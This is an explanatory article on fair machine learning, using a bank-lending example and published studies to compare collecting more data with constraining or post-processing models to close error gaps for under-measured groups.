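# Collecting more data or constraining the model: two remedies for unfair predictions about under-measured groups

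## How can too little data make a model unfair?

Banks, hospitals, courts and employers use statistical models to predict, for example, whether a borrower will repay, a patient will survive intensive care, or a defendant will be arrested again. These models learn from records of past cases, and they often make more mistakes about one group of people than about another. Researchers in fair machine learning, who study these differences, have put much of their effort into changing the model. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) argued instead for collecting better data when a model does badly on a group because its records of that group are few or poor.

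For example, a bank might train a model on records of past loans. Each record lists facts about the borrower (number of accounts, years of credit history, missed payments) and whether the borrower repaid or defaulted. The model gives each new applicant a score, which is their estimated chance of repayment, and the bank approves everyone whose score is above a cutoff. Applicants belong to two groups, A and B, and the model is much worse at telling good borrowers from bad ones in group B than in group A.

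### Too few people, or too few facts

The bank may have lent mostly to group A. Suppose it has 10,000 loan records from A and 200 from B. Training picks the rule that makes the fewest mistakes over all 10,200, so missing a pattern found only in B adds little to the total. For example, many of B's members may do seasonal work, so that a missed payment in winter means little. The 200 records are also a small sample, and a different 200 could have produced a noticeably different rule for the same people. *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020) bounds how far a group's error rate among new people can stray from its error rate in the training records. The bound shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of records from that group, so a guarantee that covers every group can be no tighter than the one for the smallest group.

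A model does not always make more mistakes about a group with few records, though. Chen and colleagues used clinical notes to predict deaths among 25,879 intensive-care patients. Hispanic patients had the lowest error of the five ethnic groups, although they made up only 3.4% of the sample and white patients made up 70.8%.

The bank may also have too few facts about each applicant in group B. It might have 10,000 records from B and still predict badly, because the typical file holds one credit card opened last year. If two applicants have identical files but only one will repay, more files like theirs will not help the bank tell them apart. Sometimes the missing facts exist but are not in the file. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, give the example of immigrant communities that have historically relied on informal lending. A borrower may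 have repaid every loan, but a bank that counts only loans from formal institutions will not see those repayments.

These shortages need different remedies, either sample collection, which means gathering records or labels (recorded outcomes) for more people, or variable collection, which means gathering more facts about each person.

Many American adults have too little credit data to be scored. In *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate*, Kambara and Luce (2025) estimate that 7.0 million adults, or 2.7%, had no credit record in December 2020. Another 9.8% had a record too thin or too old to score. In 2015, the CFPB, the US regulator of consumer finance, had reported that Black and Hispanic adults were more likely than white adults to fall into either category. The 2025 correction revised that report's totals, roughly halving the number of adults with no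 record, but did not redo the breakdown by group.

In mortgage lending, the shortage seems to be mainly of facts about each applicant. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, used the credit files of 50 million consumers to check how well a widely used credit score had predicted default among mortgage applicants. Their main measure was the AUC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen repayer above a randomly chosen defaulter. It was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest. They then trained their own models on 364,979 applicants, 22.9% of them from minorities. The gap between minority and other applicants stayed virtually the same when they gave both groups equal weight in training, and also when they fitted a separate model to each group.

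Reweighting cannot create information, so that test alone would be weak evidence against a shortage of people. But the sample held more than 80,000 minority applicants, and when Blattner and Nelson cut the non-minority sample to the same size, predictions for non-minority applicants did not get much worse. The contents of the files mattered far more. The AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with ten to fourteen, and minority consumers were about twice as likely to have only one or two. Differences of this kind, together with past defaults and a narrow mix of loans, accounted for 46% to 53% of the gap. The rest is harder to explain. Poorer and minority borrowers may have less stable incomes, which would make their defaults harder for anyone to predict. Extra data also has to be informative to help, and adding records of payday loans did not change the gap.

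### Counting the mistakes

Suppose the bank scores 1,000 applicants from A and 200 from B, and that 80% of each group would repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 720 | 112 |
| Would repay, rejected | 80 | 48 |
| Would default, approved | 40 | 12 |
| Would default, rejected | 160 | 28 |
| False negative rate | 80 of 800 = 10% | 48 of 160 = 30% |
| False positive rate | 40 of 200 = 20% | 12 of 40 = 30% |
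| Error rate overall | 120 of 1,000 = 12% | 60 of 200 = 30% |

The false negative rate is the share the model rejects among people who would repay, and the false positive rate is the share it approves among people who would default. An error gap is the difference between the groups in a chosen error rate. Here it is 20 percentage points for false negatives, 10 for false positives and 18 for all errors together.

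*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) defines two standards that rule out such gaps, and the bank's model fails both. A model meets equal opportunity if its false negative rate is the same for every group, so people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to. It meets equalized odds if its false positive rate is also the same for every group.

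Which error rate to focus on depends on how the decision affects people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests focusing on false negatives for a screening test that only triggers a second look, and on false positives for a decision to detain someone. In lending, a false negative denies a loan to someone who would have repaid it, while a false positive costs the bank money and may also damage the credit of the person who could not repay.

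A real lender could not fill in the table's two rows of rejected applicants, because it sees repayment only for the people it approved. Blattner and Nelson worked around this by looking at whether rejected mortgage applicants fell behind on their other debts, such as car loans and credit cards.

Another possible target is low worst-group error, which is the error rate of the group for which the model does worst, here 30%. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) describes a way of training models to make the worst group's loss as small as possible. The table shows why someone might prefer this target to equality. The bank could close its false negative gap by turning away another 160 good borrowers from group A. Both rates would then be 30% and equal opportunity would hold, but worst-group error would still be 30% and nobody in group B would be better off. Diana and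 colleagues warn that equalizing error rates can work this way.

Calibration is a standard for scores, not for the decisions based on them. For example, in each group, 80% of the people who receive a score of 80% should repay. A model can meet this standard with almost no information about individuals. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) notes the extreme case, in which everyone in a group receives that group's average as their score. If the bank had no facts that distinguished the members of B from one another, it could score all 200 of them at 80% and be perfectly calibrated. A cutoff of 82% would then reject all of them, including the 160 who would repay.

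When the groups have different base rates (here, the share who would repay), an imperfect model cannot be calibrated in both groups and also have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate in both. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a version of this for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, and Chouldechova (2017) proved one for yes-or-no decisions in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*.

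Chouldechova's version rests on an identity that one can check against the table:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV is the share of approved applicants who repay. In group A, 720 of the 760 approved applicants repay, so PPV is 18 in 19. If only 60% of group B are good borrowers, 120 would repay and 80 would default. To match group A's false negative rate, the bank must approve 108 of the 120. To match its PPV as well, the bank can approve only 6 of the 80 defaulters, a false positive rate of 7.5%, against 20% in group A. The theorem still holds with better data, but its two exceptions are equal base rates and perfect prediction, so the possible conflict gets smaller as predictions improve.

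### What the bank can do about it

Only two of the usual remedies, sample collection and variable collection, add new information. In sample collection, the bank obtains loan records from more members of group B. In variable collection, it asks for more facts about each applicant. The Federal Reserve's *Alternative Data* (2025) lists several candidates, including rent and utility payments, regular deposits and overdraft history.

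The other methods use records the bank already has. A fairness constraint limits the error gap during training. Resampling and reweighting repeat, drop or weight existing records so that group B counts for more in training. Post-processing changes the trained model's scores, cutoffs or decisions without changing the model itself, for instance by setting a lower cutoff for group B.

Chen and colleagues claim that where unfairness comes from small samples or unmeasured variables, the remedy should be "data collection, rather than … constraining the model". Their main reason is that constraining a model may make it less accurate, and in medicine or criminal justice an extra error can do grave harm. Some post-processing methods equalize error rates by randomizing some predictions, which they call unjustifiable for a task such as scoring how ill a patient is. Collecting data costs money but avoids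 sacrificing accuracy. They also had some evidence that it works. In a test on US census records, going from 1,000 to 10,000 training records cut the gap between men's and women's false negative rates in predicting income by 40%.

The two approaches can work together. Hardt and colleagues had argued two years earlier that a fairness standard gives a lender a reason to collect better data. Without one, the lender may not find it worth the expense to predict well for a small group, and borrowers in that group who would repay are rejected as a result. Under equal opportunity, the lender bears the cost of its poor predictions and can reduce that cost by predicting better.

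Chen and colleagues did not consider where the data came from or any historical bias in the labels, so their analysis does not cover a bank that was quicker to record a default against members of group B. They also assumed that differences in error between groups are discriminatory, though they granted that in some domains they may not be.

"Unfair" here likewise means unequal error, but many people use the word differently. Demographic parity requires equal approval rates regardless of who would repay, and the bank in the table doesn't meet it, since it approves 76% of group A and 62% of group B. Other definitions in Mitchell and colleagues' catalogue require a model to treat similar individuals alike, or to apply the same cutoff to everyone with the same score. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues that equal false positive rates are not a measure of fairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia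 of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* also covers complaints that involve no comparison between people. Chouldechova, whose own result is purely statistical, calls fairness a social and ethical concept.

Even in its narrow sense, the claim covers only gaps caused by too little data. If the model is too simple to fit group B, another 10,000 records may change very little. Chen and colleagues therefore want the bank to split each group's error into bias, variance and noise before it spends anything.

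## How can one tell whether an error gap comes from the data or the model?

If the bank had lent to different people, it would have trained a somewhat different model. Chen and colleagues therefore look at a group's expected error, its average error over all the training sets of the same size that the bank might have drawn. They split it into three parts. Noise is the error that even the best possible rule would make, given the facts on file. Bias is the error added when most of the possible models make a different prediction from that rule. Variance is the error added because the models' predictions differ from one another.

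Suppose several hundred applicants in group B have identical files, and 70% of them would repay. The best rule approves them all and is wrong for 30% of them, so the noise for these applicants is 0.30. If 80% of the models the bank might have trained would approve them, the majority decision matches the best rule's, so the bias is 0. The variance is 0.20, the share of models that differ from the majority. If only 20% of the models would approve them, the majority decision differs from the best rule's, so the bias is 1.

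Averaging over everyone in a group gives

group error = noise + bias + variance

and subtracting one group's error from the other's gives

error gap = difference in noise + difference in bias + difference in variance

The same split works for false negative rates, false positive rates and mean squared error, the average squared difference between predicted and true values. For error rates, the noise and variance terms are multiplied by weights, which cause some problems.

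| Part that is larger in one group | Typical cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The recorded facts say less about that group's outcomes | Variable collection |
| Bias | The model is too simple to fit that group's pattern | A more flexible model |
| Variance | There are few records from that group | Sample collection |

Bias often comes from fitting a straight line to a curved relationship. The line may follow the curve closely over a short stretch, and if most of group A falls in that stretch and most of group B outside it, the model will predict A more accurately however many records it is trained on. A more flexible model can fix this, but it needs more data to fit well. When Chen and colleagues fitted a separate model to each group, the errors for both groups went up because each model was trained on fewer records.

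Variance can also differ between groups for reasons other than sample size. In *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025), two groups share a single model. Any mistake in estimating the model affects both groups, but it can increase prediction error more for one because the recorded facts are distributed differently in each group.

### When one group is noisier

Chen and colleagues prove that if noise differs between the groups, no model can close the gap in expected error without new information or added bias or variance. The best possible rule has no bias and no variance, so its gap equals the difference in noise. Without new information, only bias or variance can offset that difference, because they are the only other components of expected error.

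Suppose the best rule that uses only the facts on file is wrong about 10% of group A and 15% of group B. No model using those facts can get B's error below 15%, so a model with equal errors must be wrong about at least 15% of group A. More records from either group would not help, since this rule is already the best one, but new facts about B's applicants might.

The bank has more freedom if it only wants to equalize one kind of mistake. It can lower B's false negative rate by approving more of B's applicants, but then it will also approve more people who default, and this departure from the best rule counts as bias. Chen and colleagues think most fairness methods likewise trade a difference in noise for a difference in bias or variance. In their view, the trade makes sense only when the model is already close to the best possible and nobody can measure more variables.

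### Learning curves

The bank cannot see the three parts directly. It can, however, see how each group's error changes with the number of records. It trains the model on a small random part of its data, measures the errors on records it has held back, and repeats this with larger and larger parts. The result is a learning curve for each group. Chen and colleagues assume that, once samples are large enough, these curves follow a power law:

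error = αn^(−β) + δ

Here n is the number of training records from the group. The first term is the error that more records can remove, where α sets its size and β sets how fast it shrinks as n grows. The limit δ is the error that would remain with unlimited records, made up of noise and any remaining bias.

Suppose α = 2 and β = 0.5 for both groups, so that the removable error is 2 divided by the square root of n. The bank has 10,000 records from group A and 400 from group B. If δ is 0.10 for A, its error is 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.12. B's error depends on its own limit:

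| Records from B | B's error if δ = 0.10 | Gap to A | B's error if δ = 0.15 | Gap to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 1,600 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

If both limits are 0.10, equal samples close the gap, and the first 1,200 extra records do most of the work. If B's limit is 0.15, a gap of 0.05 survives equal samples, and it would survive unlimited ones too. The bank would then need a better model or more facts about each applicant. (The example ignores whatever the model learns about B from A's records.)

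Real curves may also differ in α and β. Chen and colleagues show that two power-law curves can then cross up to twice, so a gap that closes as the sample grows may later reopen.

### Three experiments

Chen and colleagues tried the method on predictions of income, deaths in intensive care and book ratings. In each case, they trained on parts of an existing dataset and treated the withheld records as the ones someone might collect, rather than gathering new data.

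The income data came from the Adult dataset, 32,561 US census records that researchers often use to test fairness methods. Chen and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year from facts such as age, education and marital status. They left sex out of the model, then compared its errors for men and women.

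| | Men | Women | Gap | Estimated gap with unlimited records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False negative rate | 0.388 | 0.448 | 0.060 | about 0.04 |
| False positive rate | 0.111 | 0.033 | 0.078 | about 0.08 |

The false negative gap fell by 40% between 1,000 and 10,000 records, but the fitted curves suggest that unlimited further records would only reduce it from 0.06 to about 0.04. The model also wrongly predicted a high income for men more than three times as often as for women. This false positive gap was already at its estimated limit of about 0.08, so more records would hardly change it. The size of the false negative gap is uncertain, because the margin of error on the women's rate alone was 0.064, which is larger than the gap.

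To find out where new variables might help, Chen and colleagues looked for groups in which the gap was unusually large. One was executives and managers, who made up 12% of the sample. Among those who earned more than $50,000, the model missed 41.2% of the women and 15.7% of the men. Among people in all other occupations who earned that much, it missed 54.3% of the women and 46.1% of the men. They suggest, but did not test, that the recorded variables may explain managers' pay better for men than for women, and that finer job categories could help.

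The intensive-care model used only the words in each patient's notes from the first 48 hours. Hispanic and black patients had very different error rates, even though almost the same share of each group died (10.3% and 10.9%). Chen and colleagues then used an algorithm to sort the notes into 50 topics, based on which words tend to occur together, and compared the groups' error rates within each topic. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 0.12 for Hispanic patients to 0.30 for patients whose ethnicity was recorded as "other". Among cardiac patients, they ranged from about 0.05 to 0.20.

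More training records did not reliably reduce the errors for cancer patients, so Chen and colleagues recommended collecting more variables, such as laboratory results and more detailed histories. This seems sensible, but the evidence for it comes from few patients. The dataset had fewer than 900 Hispanic patients, and each test used a fifth of the data, so any one test can have included only a few Hispanic patients with cancer.

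The book experiment provides the strongest support for collecting more data. Chen and colleagues predicted star ratings from the text of 13,244 Goodreads reviews, 18% of which were of books by women. The mean squared error was 0.224 for books by men and 0.358 for books by women. Adding more words to the model's vocabulary lowered the errors without narrowing the gap. In a separate test with a simpler model, Chen and colleagues kept the number of training reviews of books by men at 1,939 and raised the number for books by women from a tenth of that to 1,939. The error for books by women started above the error for books by men and fell far below it, so equal numbers of reviews did not produce equal errors.

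The fitted limits in this experiment, 0.0011 for men's books and 0.0013 for women's, are hard to believe. Chen and colleagues concluded from them that noise contributed almost nothing to the gap. Limits this low would mean that a model with enough reviews to learn from could predict almost every star rating exactly from the text, but people who write much the same thing about a book surely don't always give it the same number of stars.

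### Measuring noise

Measuring noise directly would require finding many people with identical records and counting how often their outcomes differ. The Adult data have 105 features once encoded, so close matches are rare. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that noise is difficult to estimate in data with many features, and that no estimate is guaranteed to approach the truth as the sample grows without further assumptions about the data.

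Chen and colleagues' estimates for the Adult data depend heavily on the method. Using one that compares each person with the five most similar people in the data, they estimated the noise at between 0.10 and 0.19 for men and between 0.04 and 0.07 for women. Since these ranges do not overlap, they took them as a sign that noise may contribute substantially to the gap. Another method, which measures how much the records of high and low earners overlap, gave an estimate of at most 0.04 for men, so at least one of the two estimates for men must be wrong.

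Even a correct estimate of noise would need careful interpretation, because noise depends on how common the outcome is. In the Adult data, about 30% of men and 10% of women earned more than $50,000, so a rule that predicted a low income for everyone would be wrong for about 30% of men and only 10% of women. Women's noise therefore cannot be above about 10%, even if their records contain nothing that helps predict their pay. A referee raised this point about the cancer patients in a published review of Chen and colleagues' paper. A group may be easier to predict because its death rate is closer to zero, in which case there may be no missing facts to collect.

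The same referee objected to calling every error gap "discrimination". A model that predicts who will become a professional quarterback will make more mistakes about men than about women, because no woman has ever become one, and this wrongs nobody. Chen and colleagues replied that they meant uses such as healthcare, employment and criminal justice, where decisions based on the model may be considered unfair. The referee was not satisfied, and also expected the paper to have little practical effect, because many organisations already have enough records to keep bias and variance small and have no good way to obtain new variables. Another referee liked the paper but thought the search for high-gap subgroups was more a proof of concept than a finished method.

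The noise and variance terms also need weights to add up to the average error. In the earlier example, 70% of the applicants would repay. If 80% of models approve them, the average error is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38, but noise (0.30) and variance (0.20) add up to 0.50. The sum is too high because a model that disagrees with the best rule is sometimes right by luck. To correct this, Chen and colleagues multiply the noise by the share of models that agree with the best rule minus the share that do not, here 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Noise then contributes 0.18, which brings the total to 0.38.

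With this weight, the contribution of noise depends on the model. Two groups with the same noise can have different noise terms because the models follow the best rule more often in one group than in the other. Chen and colleagues say in the main text that noise cancels out when one compares two models on the same data. That is true of squared error but not generally of error rates, and their supplement notes a related failure when comparing groups. Better definitions would not solve the problem, because Heskes (2025), in *Bias-variance decompositions*, shows that no split of right-or-wrong errors can add up to the total while also keeping noise independent of the model and variance independent of the true outcomes. The book experiment avoids this problem because it used squared error, but the other two do not.

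### Extrapolating the limit

A learning curve avoids the need to measure noise directly, but the bank still has to estimate δ from samples that are much smaller than the ones it is asking about. Very different limits can fit the same measurements. Suppose the true curve for group B is the one in the example above, with a limit of 0.10, and the bank measures B's error at sample sizes from 100 to 400 records. A curve with half that limit fits almost as well:

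| Records from B | 2n^(−0.5) + 0.10 | 1.37n^(−0.37) + 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.300 | 0.299 |
| 200 | 0.241 | 0.243 |
| 400 | 0.200 | 0.199 |
| 10,000 | 0.120 | 0.095 |
| Unlimited | 0.100 | 0.050 |

Between 100 and 400 records, the curves differ by at most 0.002. If the bank measured an error rate of 0.24 on 1,000 test applicants, the standard error would be about 0.014, so the bank could not tell which curve was right. Yet with equal samples, B's error would match group A's under one curve and fall below it under the other.

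Chen and colleagues had the same difficulty with synthetic data whose true noise they knew. They trained models on samples of between 32 and about 131,000 records and extrapolated from several sample sizes in that range. They say the results illustrate how hard it is to estimate the limits accurately, because the removable part of the error dominates the curve at practical sample sizes.

Power laws usually describe the measured part of the curve well. In *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data*, Ding (2026) had 127 people follow the same written protocol on 18 datasets, including Adult. Of the 1,648 curves they fitted, 77.7% matched the measurements closely (R² above 0.8). But the exponent β typically varied by about 14% between people using the same data and kind of model. They used the same random seed, so Ding attributes the variation to choices the protocol left open,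 such as how to fill in missing values.

Ding's results also show why one should not read δ as pure noise. Noise is a property of the data and should be the same for any model, but the median fitted limit was 0.208 for boosting, which builds decision trees one after another to correct earlier mistakes, and 0.110 for random forests. Some of that difference could be lasting bias. But when trained on all the data, boosting was the most accurate method on half of the datasets and random forests on a third. So either random forests would overtake boosting on much larger samples, or some of the fitted limits are wrong.

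Some learning curves do not have the assumed shape. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) examined curves from 265 datasets and found that about 14% were significantly ill-behaved, meaning that the error rose at some point as the sample grew, or that the gains did not diminish steadily. The share was 3.0% for random forests and 5.3% for logistic regression, the main models in the income and intensive-care experiments, but 37.7% for linear discriminant analysis, another common method. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025), some groups' errors did not improve when the training data included more of their members, which made it hard to fit a power law reliably. A flat curve can still help the bank, since it suggests that more records of the same kind would waste money.

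The forecast also depends on new data coming from the same distribution as the old, as *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) points out. A bank that bought group B's records from a lender in another region could not rely on a curve fitted to its own customers.

### Other ways to separate data from model

Variance is the easiest of the three parts to measure. The bank can draw many random samples from its own training records, with replacement, train a model on each, and count how often the models disagree about the same applicant. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, did this with 101 random forests at a time. On COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether defendants will reoffend, the forests split almost evenly on nearly a quarter of people. But they disagreed almost equally about white and non-white defendants, so this variance would contribute little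 to an error gap. In the Adult data, the forests agreed about most people but disagreed more about men than about women.

Cooper and colleagues then combined the models' votes and declined to make a prediction where the models disagreed too much. In most of the datasets they tested, the error gap nearly vanished without any fairness constraint. Adult was one of two exceptions, which fits the evidence that part of its gap does not come from variance. However, the error rates cover only the people for whom the combined model made a prediction. In one test on Adult, the models were wrong about close to 40% of the people left out. Some of the gaps in the other datasets may therefore have shrunk because the hardest cases were no longer counted.

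To separate data from model, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) instead estimates the highest accuracy that any model could reach while keeping the gap below a chosen size, if its designer knew the population exactly. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference between perfect accuracy and this limit to the data, and the difference between the limit and an actual model's performance to the model. To test the effect of missing values, they erased 10% of the entries for men in the Adult data and 10%, 50% or 70% of those for women, filling each blank with the most common value. As more of the women's entries were erased, the highest achievable accuracy fell, and so did the accuracy of models trained under a fairness constraint, as one would expect from Chen and colleagues' proof. However, Wang and colleagues treated each dataset as if it were the whole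 population, so the bank cannot use their experiments to determine whether it has too few records.

The bank could easily compute noise if it knew each applicant's true chance of repaying. The best guess about someone with a 70% chance is wrong 30% of the time, and a group's noise is the average of these error rates over its members. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) extends this calculation to find the lowest error possible under a limit on the gap. It proves that its estimates approach the true minimum as the sample grows, provided the chances are correct.

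That condition is reasonable for some tasks. One of Sharma and colleagues' datasets consists of photographs that many people labelled, so the share of people who chose a label can stand in for its probability. But each loan has only one outcome, so the probability of repayment can't be estimated the same way. For the Adult data, the researchers used the scores of a logistic regression instead. A weak model will then look like poor data. If a model gave everyone in group B a score of 80%, and 80% of them repaid, the calculation would put the group's noise at 20%, even if a better model could use the same data to tell who would repay.

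The bank may learn more by changing one thing at a time and watching the gap, as Blattner and Nelson did with US credit files. Reweighting, separate models and smaller samples barely changed the gap. It was also similar whether they used a simple logistic regression on 35 facts or more flexible models on 219. The separate models for each group relied on much the same facts in much the same way. These results make bias and variance less likely causes, and the contents of the files the most likely one.

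Ruling out causes this way is only as reliable as the range of models one tries, and it does not show which missing variables would close the gap. Chen and colleagues advise estimating how useful a new variable would be before paying to collect it for a large sample.

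## What can constraints and resampling achieve with the data already in hand?

If more data would take years to gather or cost too much, the bank can still change how it trains its model, or how it turns scores into decisions, using only the records it has.

### Training under a constraint

Under a fairness constraint, the bank looks for the model with the fewest mistakes among those whose error gap is small enough. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, showed how to do this with any training algorithm that lets some mistakes cost more than others. For equal opportunity, the problem is

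minimize error, subject to |FNR of group g − FNR overall| ≤ ε for every group g

where ε is the largest difference the bank will tolerate. The method compares each group with the overall rate, so two groups can differ from each other by up to 2ε, as *BiMi Sheets* (2025) points out.

Suppose the bank trains on the 1,200 applicants in the first table and sets ε at 0.02. An ordinary model rejects 10% of the 800 people in group A who would repay and 30% of the 160 in group B, which is 13.3% of all 960. Group B is far over the limit, so the method adds a penalty to the error:

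error + λ × (FNR of group B − FNR overall − ε)

Rejecting one more good borrower from B raises B's rate by 1/160 and the overall rate by 1/960, which widens the difference. Rejecting one more from A raises only the overall rate, which narrows it. If an ordinary mistake costs 1, rejecting a good borrower now costs 1 + 6.25λ in group B and 1 − 1.25λ in group A. Training then goes in a loop:

1. Train a model with the current costs. At the start, every mistake costs 1.
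2. Measure each group's false negative rate.
3. Raise λ if the difference is above ε, and lower it if the difference is below.
4. Work out the new costs and train again.

At λ = 0.2, for example, rejecting a good borrower is weighted 2.25 in group B and 0.75 in group A, so the next model will tend to approve more borderline applicants from B. The loop stops when neither a different model nor a different penalty would improve the result by more than a small amount.

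The result is a mixture of all the models trained along the way. For each new applicant, the bank picks one of them at random and follows its decision. This lets the bank meet the limit on average even if no single model can do so without losing too much accuracy. But the bank has to keep every model, which *FIFA* (2022) notes is less practical when the models are large. Agarwal and colleagues also offer a version that tries a grid of fixed penalties and keeps the single best model. That works for two groups, but equalized odds with four groups would require searching over six penalties at once, which they consider impractical.

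The method needs to know each person's group during training but not afterwards, which helps a lender that cannot ask applicants for their group. Guarantees are harder to give for large neural networks. *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the algorithms for training these networks under constraints and found no standard method, and none with guarantees for the general problem.

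### How much data a constraint needs

To limit a gap, the bank has to measure it, and it has few people from group B to measure it on. Suppose it has 200 records from B and holds back a quarter of them for testing. Of those 50 people, 40 repaid, and the model would have rejected 12 of the 40. The measured false negative rate is 0.30, with a standard error of

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 40) ≈ 0.07

Group B's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 44%. If group A's rate is 10%, the gap could be anywhere from 6 to 34 percentage points. A 2-point limit on the gap means little here, because one borrower changes B's measured rate by 2.5 points.

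| Good borrowers from B in the test | Standard error | Likely range of the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.072 | 16% to 44% |
| 160 | 0.036 | 23% to 37% |
| 640 | 0.018 | 26% to 34% |
| 2,100 | 0.010 | 28% to 32% |

Agarwal and colleagues' guarantees have the same weakness. They prove that their method comes close to the lowest error possible under the constraint, and that the gap shrinks as the whole dataset grows. But the amount by which the model may break the constraint on new people depends on the number of records in each combination of group and outcome, and typically shrinks with the square root of that number. For equalized odds, the bank would also have to constrain the false positive rate, and only 40 of its 200 records from group B are of people who defaulted, so another 10,000 records from group A would barely help.

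A constraint can also fail when the model is flexible enough to memorize its training records. If the model makes no mistakes on them, the gap in error rates between groups is zero there and the constraint does nothing, however large the gap is among new applicants.

Hardt and colleagues avoided the issue of sample size by assuming that the bank knows the true error rates in each group. They thought this reasonable when the groups and outcomes are fairly well balanced, but the assumption often fails for an under-measured group.

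### Equal errors by lottery

The bank can usually reach equal opportunity in post-processing by lowering B's cutoff until both groups have the same false negative rate. Two applicants with the same score may then get different answers. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general conflict, since making groups equal often requires treating similar individuals differently.

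Equalized odds is harder to achieve, because a lower cutoff reduces false negatives but increases false positives. If the scores are less informative in group B, there may be no useful way to equalize both rates with one cutoff per group. Hardt and colleagues therefore make the decisions for group A less accurate by randomizing some of them. They set two cutoffs for a group, approve everyone above the higher one, reject everyone below the lower one, and toss a weighted coin for those in between.

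The effect is easiest to see if the bank has only its yes-or-no decisions to work with. It approves 90% of A's good borrowers and 20% of A's defaulters, against 70% and 30% in group B. Suppose a default costs it five times as much as a good loan it misses. Its cheapest way to equalized odds is to leave B's decisions alone and bring A's down to match:

| Group A's 1,000 applicants | Before | After |
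|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 720 | 560 |
| Would repay, rejected | 80 | 240 |
| Would default, approved | 40 | 60 |
| Would default, rejected | 160 | 140 |

To get there, the bank rejects a random 24% of the people in group A it would have approved and approves a random 19% of those it would have rejected. It turns away 160 more good borrowers and lends to 20 more people who will default, without benefiting anyone in group B.

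With real scores the damage can be smaller, but Hardt and colleagues still found it substantial. They used 301,536 US credit scores from 2003 and imagined a lender that breaks even on people with an 82% chance of avoiding default. They then calculated how much of its maximum profit it would keep under various rules for choosing cutoffs by race:

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Same cutoff for everyone | 99.3% |
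| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Equalized odds cost more than twice as much as equal opportunity because it required classifying everyone "as poorly as the hardest group". It also made loans slightly harder to get for good borrowers of every race.

*On Fairness and Calibration* uses a different lottery, for a bank that wants to equalize one error rate and keep its scores calibrated. The bank gives randomly chosen people in the better-predicted group the group's average score instead of their own. Suppose good borrowers score 90% on average in group A and 85% in group B, and the average score for all applicants is 80% in both. Giving a score of 80% to a random 500 of group A's 1,000 members lowers the average for its good borrowers to 85%, matching group B. The scores remain calibrated, but they no longer reflect what the bank knew about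 each of those 500 people.

The paper objects that its own method only makes predictions worse for one group and chooses at random which members of that group are harmed. Another method might spread the harm more fairly, but the paper proves that no method could meet both conditions with fewer errors unless someone finds a better model for the group with the higher error rate.

The lottery does not always work. The paper tried to match the false positive rates of black and white defendants in the COMPAS data while keeping the scores calibrated, but this would have required predictions for white defendants that were worse than giving all of them the same average score. The paper concludes that the most meaningful change would be to improve predictions for black defendants by collecting more data or using better variables. Hardt and colleagues similarly recommend their own post-processing step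 only when better variables and more data are no longer an option. Even so, *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) calls post-processing a standard tool for equalizing error rates, and it appeals because it doesn't require retraining the model.

### Levelling down

Levelling down means making a better-off group worse off only to close a gap. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that it is a normal result of asking for equality and accuracy together.

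In a hypothetical example, a model that screens for lung cancer misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. A hospital can reclassify some Black patients from low to high risk, starting with those the model is least sure about. This catches more cancers but also leads to more unnecessary scans. At some point the extra false alarms become unacceptable, and a gap may still remain. The hospital can then close it only by reclassifying some white patients from high to low risk, which means missing cancers it would have caught.

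An algorithm that closes the gap with as few extra mistakes as possible will usually change decisions in both groups from the start, because both have borderline cases, and changing those reduces accuracy only slightly. The reductions method makes this explicit. In the bank example, the cost of rejecting a good borrower from group A is 1 − 1.25λ, so it falls as soon as the penalty λ rises above zero. If λ goes above 0.8, the cost is negative, and training rewards the model for rejecting people in group A who would repay.

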